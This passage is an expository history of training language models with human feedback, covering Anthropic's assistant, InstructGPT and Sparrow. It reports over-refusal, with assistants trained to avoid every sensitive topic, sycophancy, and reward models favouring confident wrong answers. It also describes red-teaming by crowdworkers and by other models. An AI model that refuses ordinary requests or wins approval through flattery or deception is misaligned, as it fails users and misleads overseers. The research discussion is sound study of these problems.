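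The workers made the problem worse by always continuing with the more harmful reply, so red-teaming conversations became steadily more harmful. After the first turn, the data rarely included thoughtful responses to harmful requests, and the preference model learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. The group had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. It recommended that others ask workers to choose the best reply, although in early trials some workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and reward harmlessness at the same time.

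For its own models, the group partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. To see why this works, suppose a model can't tell whether a certain kind of question is harmful or innocent. Refusing earns 2 points if the question is harmful and −1 if it is innocent, while answering earns −2 if it is harmful and 1 if it is innocent.

| Share of harmful questions | Average reward for refusing | Average reward for answering |
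|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 25% | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Refusing earns more reward than answering if more than a third of the questions are harmful. Changing the proportion of harmful questions therefore shifts the model between refusing and answering, but it doesn't teach the model which questions are harmful. Bai and colleagues found they could produce assistants that avoided every sensitive topic or ones that nearly always engaged.

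They also tried a way to reject harmful requests without any reward. A program measured how far the language model's internal representation of a request was from its representations of ordinary requests for help. It ranked a random harmful request as stranger than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time with no harmful examples to learn from, and 94% of the time with ten. Such a filter could work alongside a trained assistant, though it may also reject requests that are merely unusual.

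### Lost and gained ability

Researchers feared that training for good behaviour would make models less capable, a loss they call an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues found that the effect depended on model size. Small models did worse on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and reading after training with human feedback. On all but a trivia test, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after the training when given only the question, and about as well as before when the prompt included worked examples.

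The group also took models already fine-tuned on Python code and trained them on comparisons from ordinary conversations, almost none of which involved code. Again, small models got worse at writing programs and large ones got better. The gain was modest, and a well-chosen prompt improved the original code model slightly more. The training probably made the model's existing knowledge of programming easier to use, since it included little code to learn from.

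The role of size itself is less certain. Almost all the human comparisons were of text from 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference models had learned from text quite unlike what the small models wrote. Small models might have lost less performance if the comparisons had used their own output. Still, the result means that experiments on small models like GPT-2 can overstate how much the training hurts performance.

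Crowdworkers preferred the best assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. The researchers warned against giving this result much weight, because the writers' questions were easy. When the researchers asked the assistant whether five is greater than seven, it answered yes. After they objected, it gave a muddled explanation that ended by calling five the smaller number.

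### InstructGPT's three stages

OpenAI had published its assistant a month before Anthropic did. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3 and requests that customers had typed into a public test page. Nearly half of these asked for new text, such as a story. OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to supply the judgments, using a test of how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups.

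1. **Imitation.** The contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. **Reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A network with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first stage answered about 31,000 prompts, and PPO trained it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

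A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons into one large set, the reward model overfitted because it was trained on each answer up to eight times. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

OpenAI met the alignment tax too. After the third stage, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading and translation. The researchers therefore added ordinary pretraining to the objective:

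$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{web text}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

The first part is the usual reward with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model produced by the first stage. The second part, with weight $\gamma$, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. Adding the second part recovered most of the lost ability. It worked better than a stronger KL penalty, which constrains the policy only on the training prompts, because pretraining text covers almost everything. The models still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

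### A small model preferred to a large one

On prompts from customers whose data hadn't been used in training, the contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with examples 71% of the time.

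Much of the gain came before any reinforcement learning. GPT-3 had only learned to continue web text, so it might follow a question with more questions. Putting examples in the prompt helped, though less than training the model to imitate the contractors. The last two stages added a substantial further gain, which is clearest when the largest InstructGPT is compared with an equally large model trained only by imitation. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Training the largest model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pretraining had needed.

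Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the model had only learned the tastes of the contractors who supplied its training data. A second group, who had supplied none, preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the first. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6%. However, both groups came from the same hiring companies, and more than 96% of the prompts were in English.

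### When InstructGPT was less toxic

The gains in safety were much smaller and appeared only under some conditions. The researchers gave InstructGPT and GPT-3 openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, preceded by different instructions.

| Instruction | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be safe and respectful | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| None | No advantage |
| Be as biased as possible | More toxic |

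Human raters and Perspective gave similar results for the first two rows. The sample contained more toxic openings than usual, so the rates themselves can't be compared with those reported for Quark or DExperts.

InstructGPT also showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. Winogender tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs to determine whom a pronoun refers to. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one about another group.

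This pattern fits the instructions given to the contractors. When a user asked for something harmful, the contractors who produced the training data were told to put helpfulness first. In the final evaluation, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers wrote that this was what they really cared about. The model had therefore learned to follow instructions, whether they asked it to be respectful or offensive. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps its greatest limitation. The comparison with Anthropic's assistant suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't make a model harmless unless the people giving the feedback reward harmlessness.

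Measuring harm was also difficult. At first, contractors marked whether each output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how somebody would use the text. For example, a toxic sentence would be harmful from a customer-service bot but useful for training a toxicity classifier. OpenAI switched to narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violence or insulted a protected group, but most of these problems were too rare in customers' prompts to show a significant difference. The clearest improvement outside preference ratings was in accuracy. In tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

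### Sparrow and its rules

DeepMind's researchers tried to make harm easier to judge by breaking it down into specific rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules for an assistant called Sparrow, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and one against offering financial advice. Sparrow was based on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and could search Google for evidence.

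Raters chose the best of several replies, and their choices trained a preference model as usual. In a second task, each rater received one rule, tried to make the assistant break it, and then reported whether it had. These reports trained a separate rule model, which takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that the assistant broke it.

Asking raters about specific rules produced better labels than asking about harm in general. When raters judged the same conversations both ways, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for general harm. Including the rule's text also helped classifiers learn from the same 538 conversations. A classifier given the text ranked a random violation above a random acceptable conversation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for one that simply predicted "unsafe". But when raters looked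 for any harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a kind of harm that no rule covered.

For reinforcement learning, the program added the preference score to the average rule score, after rescaling each to a common spread. It also used a KL penalty and let Sparrow write the user's side of some conversations. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies much more but *increased* rule-breaking. Adding the rule score reduced it, as did adding hostile conversations to the training prompts, and the two together worked best. (The same loop can also search for failures, as when Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, rewarded a model for writing questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot.)

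When people tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. The original model did so roughly three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). Ordinary users would presumably see fewer violations, since most aren't trying to cause them.

Reinforcement learning doesn't deserve all the credit for that figure. Sparrow also drafted eight replies to each message and showed the one with the highest value of

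$$\frac{e^{R}}{e^{R}+e^{\bar R}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i\right)^{1/n},$$

where $R$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar R$ the average preference score, and $q_i$ the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The second factor is a geometric mean, so with many rules a single violation costs surprisingly little. Suppose there are 23 rules, and one reply is almost certain to break one of them.

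| Reply | Preference factor | Rule factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, follows every rule | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One point better, 99% likely to break one rule | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The formula picks the reply that breaks the rule. Using the lowest $q_i$ instead of the mean would have prevented this, but a single false alarm could then have ruled out a good reply.

Sparrow didn't get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues think this was likely in part because web searches often turned up convincing support for medical claims and even for stereotypes. They had also collected less data on these rules to protect the raters, who could skip distressing tasks.

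### Bias that no single reply reveals

An assistant can follow every rule and still be biased across its answers. For example, it might rarely name a woman when people ask about notable scientists, even if no single answer is objectionable. Khalifa and colleagues had faced the same difficulty with the biographies GPT-2 generated.

Glaese and colleagues measured such bias on a scale where 0 means stereotyped answers are as common as ones that contradict the stereotype, and 1 means all answers are stereotyped. After reinforcement learning, the score on Winogender rose from 0.06 to 0.10. On questions whose correct answer was "I don't know", the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. This seems to be partly because the trained model said "I don't know" less often and tended to choose the stereotype when it guessed. Raters usually prefer an answer to no answer,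 so a reward based on their preferences could plausibly have caused this.

Bai and colleagues also found that training changed the model's tone more than its biases. The trained model wrote more positively about every racial and religious group they tested, but its gender biases stayed close to those of the original model. These results and OpenAI's make it fairly clear that the loop of 2022 could reduce offensive replies without reducing bias.

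### The dispute over what the research did for safety

Researchers who worry about much more powerful AI disagreed about whether this work was progress. Critics argued that it mainly made language models easier to sell. They expected popular chatbots to attract money and competitors, which would bring dangerous systems sooner, before anyone knew how to control them. Some critics added that the training hides a model's faults without removing their causes, giving people a false sense of security.

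Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method for Atari games and then for GPT-2, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). In his view, the simplest plausible plan for controlling AI is to have people evaluate what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected the plan to fail eventually, because people can't evaluate everything. But in 2017 most researchers thought even the basic version was impractical, so few took an interest in its deeper problems. Building the basic version made it possible to study those problems, and more ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, need the same components.

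Christiano also thought the work had sped up AI very little, because imitation worked nearly as well for commercial purposes and other companies would have adopted human feedback soon anyway. Christiano guessed that personal involvement in this and other early language-model work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Holding the method back could have been worse, since people would have underestimated what models could do and then caught up in a rush. To study faults that human feedback might hide, researchers can still train models without it.

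One critic replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that the chat format, the easy access and two years of progress the public hadn't noticed mattered more. He said a model that had only imitated good conversations would have had a similar effect. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he added that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have made something equally good without the earlier work.

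The InstructGPT results give some support to each side. If contractors preferred the fully trained model to pure imitation 73% of the time, "nearly as well" seems too strong a description of what users notice. OpenAI also reported that the training improved helpfulness more than making a model 100 times larger, and recommended it as the better investment, which is close to what the critics feared. But imitation alone had already put the model well ahead of GPT-3, and it might have been enough for a popular chatbot. The dispute then depends on how long other companies would have taken to build one, which can't be tested.

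Critics and defenders agreed more about the method's limits. Some are practical and should shrink with effort, such as careless labels, unrepresentative workers and error-prone reward models. Others are inherent in the approach, because a single reward has to represent people who disagree with one another, and people can't reliably reward what they can't judge.

Anthropic's experiments contain clear examples of the second kind. Workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although they could have found this out by clicking. In a test on American elections, the preference model scored a confident answer with subtle errors far above one that admitted ignorance. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* argues that such training rewards whatever wins people's approval, including deception, and cites the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. It also lists sycophancy, or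 insincere agreement with the user's opinions. The 2022 evidence shows that people reward convincing mistakes. It doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, but the training signal would be the same in either case. This is a good reason to keep other safeguards around a trained model, and for companies to publish who gave the feedback and what those people were told to reward.

### After ChatGPT

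When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a method that a few research groups had tried on summaries and film dialogue became part of a product for the general public. In 2026 developers still sample outputs, score them and update the model in much the same way, often with a KL penalty, but programs that check answers now supply much of the reward. They still use reward models where no such check exists, as in the work of Baldo and colleagues on counselling and fiction.
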